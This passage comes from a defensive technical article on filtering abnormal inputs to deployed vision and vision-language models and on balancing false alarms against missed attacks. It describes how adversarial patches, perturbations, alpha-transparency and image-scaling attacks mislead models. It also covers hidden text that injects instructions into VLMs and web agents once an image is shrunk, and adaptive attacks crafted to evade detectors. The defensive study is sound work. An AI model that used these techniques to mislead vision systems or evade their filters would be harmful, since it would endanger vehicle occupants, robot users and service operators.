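# Detecting Abnormal Inputs to Deployed Vision Models, and Balancing False Alarms Against Missed Attacks

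## What an input filter does and how its errors are counted

A vision model is a computer program trained on many example images to interpret new ones. It can name what a picture shows, draw a box around each pedestrian in a street, or answer a question about a scene. Vision models are now used in cars, robots, identity checks and software agents that read screenshots. In all of these settings, the model's output affects what happens next, such as whether a car brakes or a bank opens an account.

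An input filter is a set of checks run on each image before the system acts on the model's output. It is meant to flag images that someone has manipulated to mislead the model, and images so unlike the training data that there is little reason to trust the model's answer. A detector within the filter scores how abnormal each image is, and the filter flags the image if its score passes a threshold. A false alarm occurs when the filter flags a clean (unmanipulated) image, and a missed attack occurs when it fails to flag a manipulated one. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

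### The path of one image

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a street to a captioning service that runs a vision-language model, which takes an image and text together and answers in text. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) describes a filter for this kind of system. Before the model writes anything, its image encoder (the part that turns pixels into a list of numbers summarising the content) processes the photograph and ten slightly altered copies, some cropped or blurred, others with masked pixels or JPEG compression. A clean photograph still shows the same street after a little blurring, so the lists of numbers stay close together. Attack images tend to be more fragile, so their lists differ more. If the copies' lists are similar enough to the original's on average, the photograph goes straight to captioning. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that about 95% of clean images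 leave the filter at this point.

For the remaining images, the model captions the original and all ten copies, and a second detector measures how much the captions disagree. This clears roughly another 1% of clean images. For those still not cleared, a separate language model writes a new caption from the details that most of the captions share. About 4% of clean images therefore get a rewritten caption after some delay, which is a minor drawback for a captioning service.

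False alarms can do more harm when the model controls a robot arm. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) tests a defence that intervenes inside a robot-control model when a detector reports an attack. In one test, the attack was a picture of a robot gripper inserted into the camera view. Without any defence, the robot completed 30.4% of its tasks in a milder setting and 4.4% in a harsher one. With the detector deciding when to intervene, it completed 46.4% and 33.6%. When the researchers removed the detector and intervened every time, as a filter with a 100% false-alarm rate would, the robot completed no tasks in either setting, which was worse than under the attack with no defence.

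The captioning filter has one detector inside the model and another that compares the model's answers. A detector can also run before the model and examine only the image. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, built detectors in which a separate image network extracts features from the image and a conventional statistical classifier uses them to label the image as patched or clean. Such a detector needs no access to the model it protects, so the buyer of a closed commercial model can use one, but it has no information about how that model processes the image.

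Some detectors read the model's internal activity, which requires access to the internals. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that attaches a small auxiliary network to a vision-language model. This network re-expresses the model's activity as 32,768 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. The detector's score is the number of active features among 256 selected because attacked images activate them more than clean ones do. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) adds a second source of evidence, the robot's joint sensors. Its detector compares the arm position they report with where the robot's control model locates the arm in the camera image. A sticker in the camera's view can change the visual estimate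 but doesn't affect the joint sensors.

The remaining option is to compare outputs. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) run two models on the same driving image. An object detection model draws boxes around things, and a segmentation model traces their outlines. On a clean image, the boxes and outlines mostly match. An attack that misleads one model usually affects the other differently, so they no longer match. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) get a similar comparison from a single model by measuring its responses to the image across a collection of general text prompts.

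All of these leave the vision model unchanged. The main alternative is adversarial training, which changes the model itself. Developers generate attacked images during training and label them correctly so that the model learns to recognise them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts this among the most promising defences, but it also lists decreased accuracy as a limitation and describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. The model is less accurate even if nobody attacks it. A filter instead causes false alarms and uses computing time, but a developer can add one to a finished model and retune it later without retraining the model. When a filter misses an attack, the image reaches a model that is as easy to mislead as it was before, which is a good reason to treat the two approaches as complements.

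### Three kinds of abnormal input

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern, often printable, designed to make a vision model err. *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a 2026 security demonstration by the chip company NVIDIA, tested attacks on PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model. When shown a photograph of a red traffic light and asked "should I stop or go?", the model answered "stop". NVIDIA then altered pixels across the whole photograph, and the model's preferred answer became "go". Another altered version produced "eject", a word that the designer of a stop-or-go system may well not have planned for. Finally, NVIDIA made a patch by confining the changes to a white square within the scene, to imitate a sticker.

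The patch needs near-perfect placement, and a shadow or some camera noise can defeat it, so NVIDIA considers patches made this way unlikely to work as physical stickers. Some printed patches are sturdier. NIST lists older experiments in which printed eyeglass frames misled face recognition and black and white stickers misled a road sign classifier. A patch can also be digital. An attacker who buys a banner advertisement controls part of the screenshot that a software agent reads, and shadows can't disrupt a patch placed there.

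A faint perturbation is a small change spread over the whole image that makes the model err while people notice little or nothing. Chen and colleagues applied such perturbations to 1,000 driving photographs, changing no colour value by more than 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One common object detection model's standard accuracy score fell from 30.2 on the clean photographs to 0.18 on the altered ones, which means it had effectively stopped detecting road users in pictures that a person could still understand.

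An unfamiliar image, called out-of-distribution in the research literature, is unlike the training data but has not been attacked. The tests of SAEgis included medical images given to a filter that had been prepared on everyday photographs. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 2% of clean images. In the worst case, the version that reads a single layer of the model flagged about 41 of 100 clean medical images (calculated from the published precision and detection rate), and a version that combines three layers flagged about 13. Such flags may be useful to an operator who wants to know when a scan has arrived at a system built for street scenes. When the filter is judged as a defense against attackers, however, any image that nobody has manipulated counts as clean, so all 41 flags are false alarms.

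Real images can fall into more than one category. Kumar and Agarwal combined existing patches with ordinary image noise of the kind cameras produce. Against one compact image classifier, the patches succeeded 4.5% of the time alone and 30.7% of the time with noise. Testing a filter only on patches in clean laboratory images is therefore easier than the conditions it will face on the street.

### What the attacker knows

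Some attackers know only that a vision model processes the images. Others know which model it is and how it works, often because its developer has published it. The most dangerous attackers know both the model and the filter, and can carry out an adaptive attack, in which they design an image to make the model produce an error and still pass the filter.

The usual names for these situations are confusing because two sets of terms overlap. NIST uses "black-box" for an attacker with little or no knowledge of the system, who may still be able to submit images and see the outputs. A "white-box" attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its defences, and "gray-box" covers everything in between. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), an early evaluation of ten detection methods, instead sorts attackers by what they know about the detector. A "zero-knowledge" attacker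 works directly on the unprotected model and does not know that a detector is present. A "limited-knowledge" attacker knows the detection scheme and how the defender trained it but does not have the trained detector, while a "perfect-knowledge" attacker has that detector too. The glossary of *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of the field, contains both sets of terms. Stopping a zero-knowledge attack is the easiest of the three tests for a detector, even though the attacker may have known everything about the vision model.

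Keeping a model secret gives limited protection. Wang and colleagues prepared patches on a public robot-control model, using one set of tasks, and then tried them on versions of the model trained further for other tasks. This represents an attacker who has never seen the deployed model or its private training data. In the published results for OpenVLA, an open model of this type, seven patch attacks each left the robot completing at most 10% of its tasks, and usually none.

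Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without mathematical optimisation. A filter should handle both optimised and cruder attacks, and a test result applies only to the kind of attack tested.

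### Scores, thresholds and rates

The detector of Chen and colleagues shows how a score comes about. A box and an outline match if they carry the same label and overlap sufficiently, for instance by half. The detector divides the number of matches by the number of objects that each model reported, which gives one fraction for object detection and one for segmentation, and combines them into a consistency score C, their harmonic mean:

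C = 2 × C(detection) × C(segmentation) ÷ (C(detection) + C(segmentation))

If a clean image has 10 boxes, 8 outlines and 8 matches, the fractions are 0.8 and 1.0, and C is 0.89. If an attack makes the object detection model report 30 objects, most of them phantoms, while segmentation still reports 8 and only 3 match, the fractions drop to 0.1 and 0.375, and C drops to 0.16. Low consistency means high abnormality, so this filter flags images whose C falls below its threshold. Reversing the sign of C gives a score that rises with abnormality, as is usual. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues observe that a threshold of 0.75 would produce false alarms and one of 0.2 would miss attacks. The scores of clean and attacked images overlap somewhere between these values, so no threshold separates them entirely.

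As an example of how errors are counted, suppose a filter is tested on 500 attacked and 500 clean images, and it detects 96% of the attacks and wrongly flags 3% of the clean images.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Clean images | 15 | 485 | 500 |
| All images | 495 | 505 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the filter flags, here 480 of 500, or 96%. The miss rate is the remaining 4%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that the filter flags, here 15 of 500, or 3%. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are attacks, here 480 of 495, or 97%. Many papers call the detection rate "recall" or "true positive rate", and the false-alarm rate "false positive rate".

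The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each come from a single row of the table, so neither changes with the number of clean images in the test. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on the base rate, the share of incoming images that are attacks. It falls sharply when attacks are rare, even if the detector is the same. The base rate in the example is 50%. The SAEgis tests also used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and Kumar and Agarwal's collection holds 40,000 patched images and 4,000 clean ones. These proportions are reasonable for a test, but most images in ordinary traffic are not attacked, as Kadvil and colleagues point out, so a precision figure from such a test should not go into a deployment plan.

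Research on unfamiliar images often reverses the terms used in research on attacks. In *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023), "positive" means familiar, so the "false positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar. For an input filter, this is the miss rate. The paper measures it at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, so the false-alarm rate is 5%.

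### The ROC curve and what the area under it can hide

A single pair of rates describes a detector at a single threshold. The right threshold depends on how an operator weighs misses against false alarms, so *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) omits accuracy, the share of all images that the detector sorts correctly (96.5% in the example above). The common solution is to try every threshold and plot a point for each, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The filter in the example is at 3% across and 96% up. The points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that no score exceeds it, to the top right, where it is so low that every score does. A detector that scores images at random produces a diagonal line, while a perfect one produces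 a line that goes straight up the left edge and then right along the top.

The area under the curve, or AUC, reduces the plot to one number, from 0.5 for random scores to 1 for perfect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With 500 attacked and 500 clean images, there are 250,000 possible pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the attacked image scores higher. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) computes the AUC this way for faulty and healthy machines, by comparing every faulty data point with every healthy one.

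A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the thresholds an operator would use. Consider two hypothetical detectors tested on the same 500 clean and 500 attacked images. Detector A scores five clean images above every attacked image, while detector B scores five attacked images below every clean image. Neither makes any other mistakes. Each puts 5 × 500 = 2,500 clean-attacked pairs in the wrong order, which is 1% of all such pairs, so each has an AUC of 0.99. An operator who can tolerate no false alarms will catch 495 of the 500 attacks with detector B but none with detector A, because any threshold low enough to catch an attack would also flag the five clean images. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) makes the same point about detectors of machine-written text, where two detectors with an AUC of 0.99 can differ greatly in quality for the user.

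Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, trace the problem with AUC to its averaging. It gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, though hardly anyone would run a filter over most of that range. Experts told them that antivirus products can tolerate perhaps one false alarm in 10,000 harmless items, or fewer. The part of the ROC curve up to that rate adds at most 0.0001 to the AUC, so a detector could fail completely there and still have a high AUC.

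The more useful figure is therefore the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. According to the survey on machine-written text, researchers report detection at 1% false alarms, and in one case at one in a million. An alternative is to compute the area under the ROC curve only up to the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. Either way, the test needs enough clean images. With 500, the smallest observable false-alarm rate above zero is 0.2%, and at a true rate of one in 10,000, a tester would need 10,000 clean images to expect one false alarm. Chen and colleagues had 1,000 clean images and the SAEgis researchers tested on 100 from each collection, so neither test can show how the detector would behave at the rates antivirus makers work with.

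Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 99.9%. All 30 pairs of models they tried exceeded 85%, and most exceeded 95%, so the choice of models matters. These results hold for an attacker who knows one of the vision models and does not account for the filter.

The choice of attacks in the test matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Škvára and colleagues concluded that comparing detectors is informative only if the test contains representative examples of the anomalies to come, a finding they call disturbing. In the SAEgis results, the single-layer version of the detector caught 95 of 100 M-Attack images when the researchers chose its features with the help of M-Attack, a recent method for producing faint perturbations. It caught 35 when they chose the features with an older attack. False alarms rose only from about 1 to about 3 in 100, so an operator watching only clean traffic would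 have had little reason to suspect a problem. The version that combines three layers caught 99 in the same test.

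## Checking the file, the camera and the scene

A filter can catch some abnormal images without learning from examples of attacks. It can check that the file is sound, that the camera has a usable view, and that the scene is consistent with other evidence. A system would normally run the checks in this order, because file checks take almost no compute, while scene checks need extra data and often the vision model's output.

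### The file

File names are easy to change, so a filter identifies the format from the first bytes of the file and accepts only the few formats the service needs. It then reads the width and height from the file's header and rejects images over a size limit, since a small file can expand into a picture large enough to exhaust the computer's memory. Finally, it decodes the image and rejects it if decoding fails. Most failures have innocent causes, such as an interrupted upload, a phone that saves photographs in a newer format, or a very large panorama. Passing these checks is only weak evidence that an image is clean, because a valid file can contain an adversarial patch or a faint perturbation.

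A valid file can also produce different pictures in different programs. Some formats store a transparency value for each pixel in an alpha channel, and a program that ignores these values displays a different image from one that applies them. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems* (Noever and McKee, 2025) simulates attacks that exploit this difference to show people one image and give models another. Flagging every transparent image would cause many false alarms, since logos and cut-out product photographs often use transparency. It is better to flatten each image onto a fixed background and give that version to both the model and any reviewers.

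Resizing can create a similar mismatch. Many systems shrink large images before the model processes them, and the simplest method keeps some pixels and drops the rest. When it shrinks an image from 896 × 896 pixels to 224 × 224, it keeps only one pixel in 16, so an upload can look harmless to a person at full size but become a different picture when shrunk.

In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, the security company Trail of Bits (2025) found this weakness in several deployed products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. Another, Vertex AI Studio, showed users the full-size image while the model received the shrunken one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not shrinking images at all or, if shrinking is unavoidable, showing users the version the model receives. However, a strict size limit rejects ordinary phone photographs. A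 resizing method that gives every pixel equal weight also prevents the attack, but it is slower and doesn't reveal that someone attempted one.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared ways of detecting such attempts. One check shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. A clean photograph comes back blurred but recognisable, while a manipulated one comes back as a different picture. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for ordinary 8-bit images is:

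PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255) − 10 × log₁₀(mean squared difference between pixels)

A mean squared difference of 100 gives about 28 decibels and one of 2,500 gives about 14, so this check flags images with low scores. A second check uses the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The altered pixels lie on an evenly spaced grid, which produces peaks at predictable positions in the spectrum. Clean images can have peaks too. Quiring and colleagues show a photograph of a car whose radiator grille produces them, and an older method that counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum would have flagged it. Checking only the positions where resizing would produce peaks avoids many of these false alarms.

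Quiring and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of clean images. When the attack replaced the entire picture, the best frequency check classified every test image correctly and the shrink-and-enlarge check classified 98.5% correctly. When the attack changed only a small area, the best frequency check was still about 90% accurate, but the shrink-and-enlarge check did no better than guessing. An attacker who knew about the frequency check could disguise the peaks, which reduced one version's accuracy on whole-picture attacks from 100% to about 62%. Quiring and colleagues argue that such an attacker could not evade the shrink-and-enlarge check, because enlarging uses every pixel of the small image. They confirmed that enlarging works this way in three common image libraries, but did not test the claim with actual attacks.

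The two checks therefore complement each other, but a filter that runs several checks needs a rule for how many must agree before it flags an image. Against small changes, three checks with a majority vote caught about 70% of attacks with no false alarms. When a single alarm was enough, the same three caught about 86% with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Adding a fourth check raised these figures to 87% and 4.9%, too small a gain in detection to justify the extra false alarms. False alarms also add up across the whole filter, since five independent checks that each flag 1% of clean images will together flag almost 5%.

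More recent attacks hide written instructions in an image that a vision-language model can read only once the image is shrunk. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* that four commercial models recovered such text from 59% of images on average at 64 × 64 pixels, but from under 6% at 336 × 336. These attacks are therefore much less likely to work on a service that never shrinks images that far. Standard clean-up steps such as JPEG compression and blurring made almost no difference.

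The ScaleGuard detector compares the text in the full-size image with the text in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It flags the image if the small versions consistently contain text that the large one lacks. ScaleGuard flagged 28 of 70 attacked images and none of 70 clean ones. Of the 42 attacked images it missed, 17 still delivered their hidden text, compared with 43 of all 70 without the detector. After an attacker with access to the detector adapted the attack for one round, ScaleGuard flagged 11 of 40 attacked images and again no clean ones. With no false alarms in 70 clean images, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. The detector also has to examine ten versions of every image, so its false-alarm rate and computing load on ordinary traffic are uncertain.

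### The camera

*Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (2016) distinguishes three ways a fixed camera can lose its view: occlusion, where something such as tape covers the lens; defocus, which blurs the picture; and movement of the camera. The basic way to detect them is to compare new frames with older ones. *Forensic Video Analytic Software* (2024) describes a system that does this with three measures of how much two images differ. Tape hides most of the familiar background at once, defocus weakens the edges of objects, and turning the camera shifts the entire scene.

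The computation takes little processing power, but older results suggest that a single measure makes a weak detector. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (2023) compared measures based on the background, on edges and on distinctive points in the scene. For moved cameras, one background measure caught only 13% of cases. Another caught 25% but produced twice as many false alarms, and an edge measure caught 60% with 4.5 times as many. Detecting defocus produced far more false alarms than detecting a covered lens, because defocus changes the picture less and so requires a more sensitive threshold. Across all three kinds of tampering, the measure with the fewest false alarms caught 20% of cases.

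Fog, water droplets and damage to the camera can blur the picture just as tampering does, and mud on the lens looks much like tape. An operator would want to know about all of these, even though they count as false alarms. Passing events are easier to exclude. The 2016 study counts only sustained events as tampering, and a filter can apply this rule by waiting until a change has lasted, say, ten seconds. A lorry that briefly fills the view then causes no alarm, but an attacker gains ten seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a car park but is far too long for a moving car. A camera on a car also has no fixed background to compare with, so its filter has to rely on other signs, such as a loss of sharpness or a spot that stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves.

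### Successive frames, second sensors and maps

A sharp, unobstructed image can still contain an adversarial patch. Consistency checks test whether the vision model's output contradicts other evidence about the scene.

| Second source | What the check compares | Main cost | Ordinary causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive frames | An object's label and position with its earlier ones | Object tracking and a delay of several frames | Dropped frames, objects passing behind others, unusual movement |
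| Lidar or radar | Objects in the camera image with objects measured at the same place | Extra hardware, alignment and synchronised clocks | Sensor dropouts, heavy rain, dirt or glare on one sensor |
| Map or context | Reported objects with those plausible at that location | A current map, or extra computation | Roadworks, new signs, rare but real events |
| Robot joint readings | The arm's measured position with its apparent position in the image | Camera calibration and access to the model's internals | A knocked camera, delayed images |

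*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which compares each object's label with the way the object moves across successive frames. A "person" who moves like a car raises an alarm. In real-world tests with patches shown on displays and by projectors, PercepGuard detected 96% of attacks on average. However, it can only check objects that the vision model reports. If a patch makes a pedestrian disappear from the model's output, PercepGuard has no label or path to compare.

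An attack can also stay consistent from frame to frame. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of camera drones that follow a target, tested such an attack, which raised fewer alarms than an ordinary umbrella on most of the models. An operator who lowered the threshold enough to catch the attack would probably get alarms from umbrellas too.

Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves, provide evidence that doesn't depend on how a surface looks to a camera. If the camera model reports an empty road where lidar measures a solid object, one of them is wrong. The comparison needs a tolerance because the sensors rarely take their measurements at exactly the same moment. A car approaching at 20 metres per second moves two metres in a tenth of a second. If the tolerance is tight, small delays cause false alarms, but if it is loose, an attack can shift an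 object's reported position by a metre or two undetected.

This option is also disappearing from some vehicles. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that Tesla's driving systems deliberately omit lidar and radar. They also warn that sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture of the surroundings, can amplify an attack's effects. A second sensor is therefore most useful to a filter that compares the sensors' data before fusion.

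A cross-check helps only if the act that misleads the first source cannot mislead the second. Stereo vision appears to offer a second opinion, since it estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. The system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. A larger shift means a closer object:

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ shift

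Repeated patterns make the matching ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this with a matching cost C(x, d), which is low when point x in one image resembles the point shifted by d pixels in the other. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n, so several shifts fit about equally well. Suppose a striped fence is 10 metres away, its correct shift is 30 pixels, and its stripes repeat every 20 pixels. Shifts of 10 and 50 pixels then fit almost as well, and they correspond to distances of 30 and 6 metres.

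In September 2026, the University of Florida announced that this weakness affected every stereo sensor, conventional algorithm and AI model its researchers and their Japanese partners had tested (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was. This was enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, stresses that stripes on a fence and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. A filter that uses stereo depth to check the camera model could therefore raise a false alarm at a fence, and a single pattern could mislead both the model and the check.

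The announcement gives no error rates, and repetition alone does not always have this effect. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was placed 7 metres away and estimated to be at 7.1 metres. More elaborate patterns can work better. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) misled stereo models with a textured vehicle. *DoubleStar* (2021) showed that glare in the two lenses can also disrupt the matching and produce false distances. The Florida team has changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and stop the system from choosing a wrong match, and has also modified the AI models. These repairs should reduce errors from repeated patterns, but both cameras still depend on the same visible light. Lidar is a more independent check against a printed or projected pattern, although an attacker can target it separately with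 a laser.

A system can use knowledge of the location or situation to check an input without a second sensor. A map can show that a motorway speed limit is implausible on a residential street, and the surroundings can make a stop sign in the middle of a field suspicious. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of reasoning to identify misclassified objects. Such checks must run fast enough for driving. Most of the delay came from the computer's main processor, and Yu and colleagues reduced it by running small tasks in parallel and reserving memory in advance. The larger difficulty is that maps become outdated. A temporary sign at roadworks contradicts the map just when the driver most needs to obey it, so discarding every sign that contradicts the map would be dangerous.

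### The robot's joint readings

The robot defence of Wang and colleagues uses the joint sensors, which a patch cannot alter, as its second source. The detector first uses the joint readings, the manufacturer's description of the arm's shape and the camera's calibration to calculate where the wrist, palm and gripper should appear. It then marks these positions on a grid laid over the image.

It then estimates where the vision model's internal features place the robot. Wang and colleagues had collected features from 1,000 clean frames for each set of tasks and summarised them in two statistical profiles, one for grid cells containing the robot and one for the background. For every cell of a new image, the detector measures how far the features are from each profile, taking into account how much they normally vary. The distance from the background profile minus the distance from the robot profile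 gives the cell's "robot-likeness". The detector converts these values into weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the cells that most resemble the robot. The final score is:

D = √(Σ wₖ × dₖ²)

Here wₖ is the weight of cell k, and dₖ is its distance from the nearest cell where the joint readings place the arm. If all the weight lies where the arm should be, D is 0. If a tenth of the weight lies on a patch ten cells away instead, D is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2 cells. If that patch is only two cells away, D is about 0.6.

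Wang and colleagues chose the threshold without using any attacks. They added patches of random noise to clean training images and picked a value at which the detector flagged fewer than 5% of the patched images. This makes the detector less likely to flag odd-looking but harmless objects and leaves a margin for ordinary clean images. They then tested the fixed thresholds on two open robot-control models, OpenVLA and π0, with four sets of simulated tasks.

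| Task set | OpenVLA: detection rate | OpenVLA: false-alarm rate | π0: detection rate | π0: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.8% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Goal | 99.5% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 0.7% |
| Object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% | 0.0% |
| Long | 91.8% | 2.3% | 91.6% | 3.0% |
| Average | 97.8% | 1.7% | 93.8% | 0.9% |

These rates are per camera frame. At 1.7%, a robot that processes five frames a second would have a false alarm about every 12 seconds if false alarms occurred at random. False alarms did little harm in the simulations, because the defence responds only by suppressing suspicious parts of the image. OpenVLA completed 68% of its tasks on clean images both with and without the defence. On a real robot arm, the detector caught the attack in all 20 trials, and the robot completed its task in 16 of them, compared with 5 of 20 without the defence. Wang and colleagues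 give no false-alarm rate for the real arm.

The joint check's advantage over purely visual detectors was clearest when the attack inserted a realistic picture of a second robot arm. On OpenVLA, the joint check had an average AUC of 0.974, while the best of five visual detectors reached 0.781 and the other four were close to guessing. The inserted arm has no strange texture to detect, but it is in the wrong place. For ordinary patches on π0, one visual detector did slightly better than the joint check, so the extra calibration is not always worthwhile.

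The score also depends on where the patch is. Wang and colleagues moved each patch through 50 positions. For OpenVLA, the AUC was at least 0.993 on three of the four task sets, even when the patch was one to three cells from the arm. On the set of long tasks, the AUC for the hardest attack rose from 0.923 close to the arm to 0.969 at seven cells or more. The same AUC for π0 rose from 0.902 to 0.952. The published distances start at one cell, which leaves out a patch stuck on the gripper. Features on the gripper add nothing to the score, however abnormal, because their distance from the expected arm is zero.

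Changes in lighting and background had little effect on how well the score separated clean from attacked images, with an AUC of at least 0.905 in every test. A moved camera is a bigger problem, because the calculation of where the arm should appear still assumes the old viewpoint. The score distinguished a camera turned by 3° from a correctly positioned one with an AUC of 0.849 for OpenVLA and 0.875 for π0, and both rose to about 0.95 at 5°. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to detect accidental displacement. But in a filter meant to catch attackers, one knock could cause repeated false alarms until someone recalibrates the camera.

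Wang and colleagues also tested patches designed to keep the score low, and found that the ones that escaped detection lost most of their effect on the robot. This test covered one type of attack on one model and one task set. Changing the threshold would not help the method detect an attack that makes the model misperceive the object it should pick up but leaves its perception of the arm intact, because such an attack creates no contradiction with the joint readings.

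## Finding adversarial patches by their appearance or the model's reaction

Many systems have a single camera and no second source to check its images against, so a filter must find a patch from the image itself or from the vision model's response to it. Both approaches work because a patch has to change the model's output from a small part of the picture. To do this, it usually contains stronger shapes, edges or colours than its surroundings, and the model's activity tends to concentrate on it. However, the same is true of many harmless objects, such as road signs, which are also small and colourful with sharp edges, and which a good driving model should respond to strongly.

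The four designs below rely on different properties of patches, so they raise false alarms on different clean images. Their results are hard to compare because some studies count how many images the detector sorts correctly, some check whether it outlines the patch accurately, and others report only how well the vision model performs after the filter has repaired the image.

### Unusual regions in the image

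The first design examines the pixels for regions that don't fit. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) assumes that the pixels of a patch follow a different statistical pattern from the rest of the image. It cuts the image into overlapping fragments of 20 × 20 pixels, starting a new one every 10 pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, gives 21 × 21 = 441 fragments.

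ODDR then finds the odd ones with an isolation forest, a standard method for detecting outliers. The forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree takes a random sample of fragments and splits it again and again, using a randomly chosen pixel and a randomly chosen cut-off, until the fragments are separated. A fragment unlike the others tends to end up alone after only a few splits. Its score is:

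score = 2^(−h ÷ c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1) ÷ n

Here h is the fragment's average number of splits across the trees, c(n) is the expected number of splits for a sample of n fragments, and H(i) is approximately ln(i) + 0.577. ODDR samples 30% of the fragments, about 132 in this example, so c(n) is 8.9. A fragment that averages 3 splits scores 0.79, and one that averages 9 scores 0.50.

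ODDR treats the highest-scoring 15 to 20% of fragments as outliers, so every image has some, including clean ones. In the example, there are 66 to 88. ODDR ignores outliers that don't belong to a cluster of at least 20 to 30 and treats each remaining cluster as a patch, so a clean image passes only if its outliers are scattered. A photograph of a sunflower against a blue sky would probably fail, because all its unusual fragments are in the same place.

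The minimum cluster size also determines which patches ODDR can find. A 38 × 38 pixel patch touches between 25 and 36 fragments, which is about enough to form a cluster. A 10 × 10 pixel patch touches nine at most, so ODDR would normally miss it. An operator could lower the minimum, but small clusters of outliers in clean images would then count as patches too.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure success by the vision model's accuracy after repair. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, patches of 38 × 38 pixels reduced one classifier's accuracy from 81.2% to 39.3%, and ODDR restored it to 79.1%. On clean images, running ODDR reduced accuracy from 81.2% to 79.8%. This small loss doesn't imply a low false-alarm rate, because the classifier may still recognise an image after a false alarm. ODDR's repair keeps most of the information in the suspicious region, which its designers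 note is helpful when the detector has picked the wrong region. An operator who wanted to reject flagged uploads, or stop a vehicle, would need to know the false-alarm rate.

ODDR was less successful at protecting models that detect people. Against one well-known patch, it restored the correct output after about 44% of successful attacks on INRIA, a set of outdoor photographs of people, and 61% on CASIA, which shows people indoors. Against a naturalistic patch, which resembles something familiar, such as an animal or a flower, it did so after 47% of successful attacks on INRIA and 90% on CASIA. One plausible reason for the gap is that outdoor backgrounds are more varied, so a patch stands out less.

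Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, call this problem signal dilution, because the rest of the image swamps a small anomaly. Their 2026 method, APEX, therefore looks for anomalies only in the parts of the image that might contain a person. A person detector normally reports a box around a person only if its confidence exceeds about 0.5. A patch can hide the person by pushing the confidence below this level, but it rarely pushes it to zero. APEX collects all the person boxes with a confidence of at least 0.1, merges overlapping ones, and examines each resulting box as a separate small image.

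This step can cause misses. In a preliminary test, boxes at the 0.1 level covered about 97% of the people in INRIA but only 81% of those in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Lowering the level to 0.025 raised the COCO figure to 94% but produced more boxes to process. APEX also discards boxes smaller than 16 × 16 pixels, so it would not examine a patch worn by someone far away.

Within each box, APEX makes two heatmaps. For the first, it blurs the image, which removes most natural texture but leaves bold artificial shapes visible. It then measures how closely each small block is related to its neighbours, using their mutual information:

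MI = Σ p(u, v) × log[p(u, v) ÷ (p(u) × p(v))]

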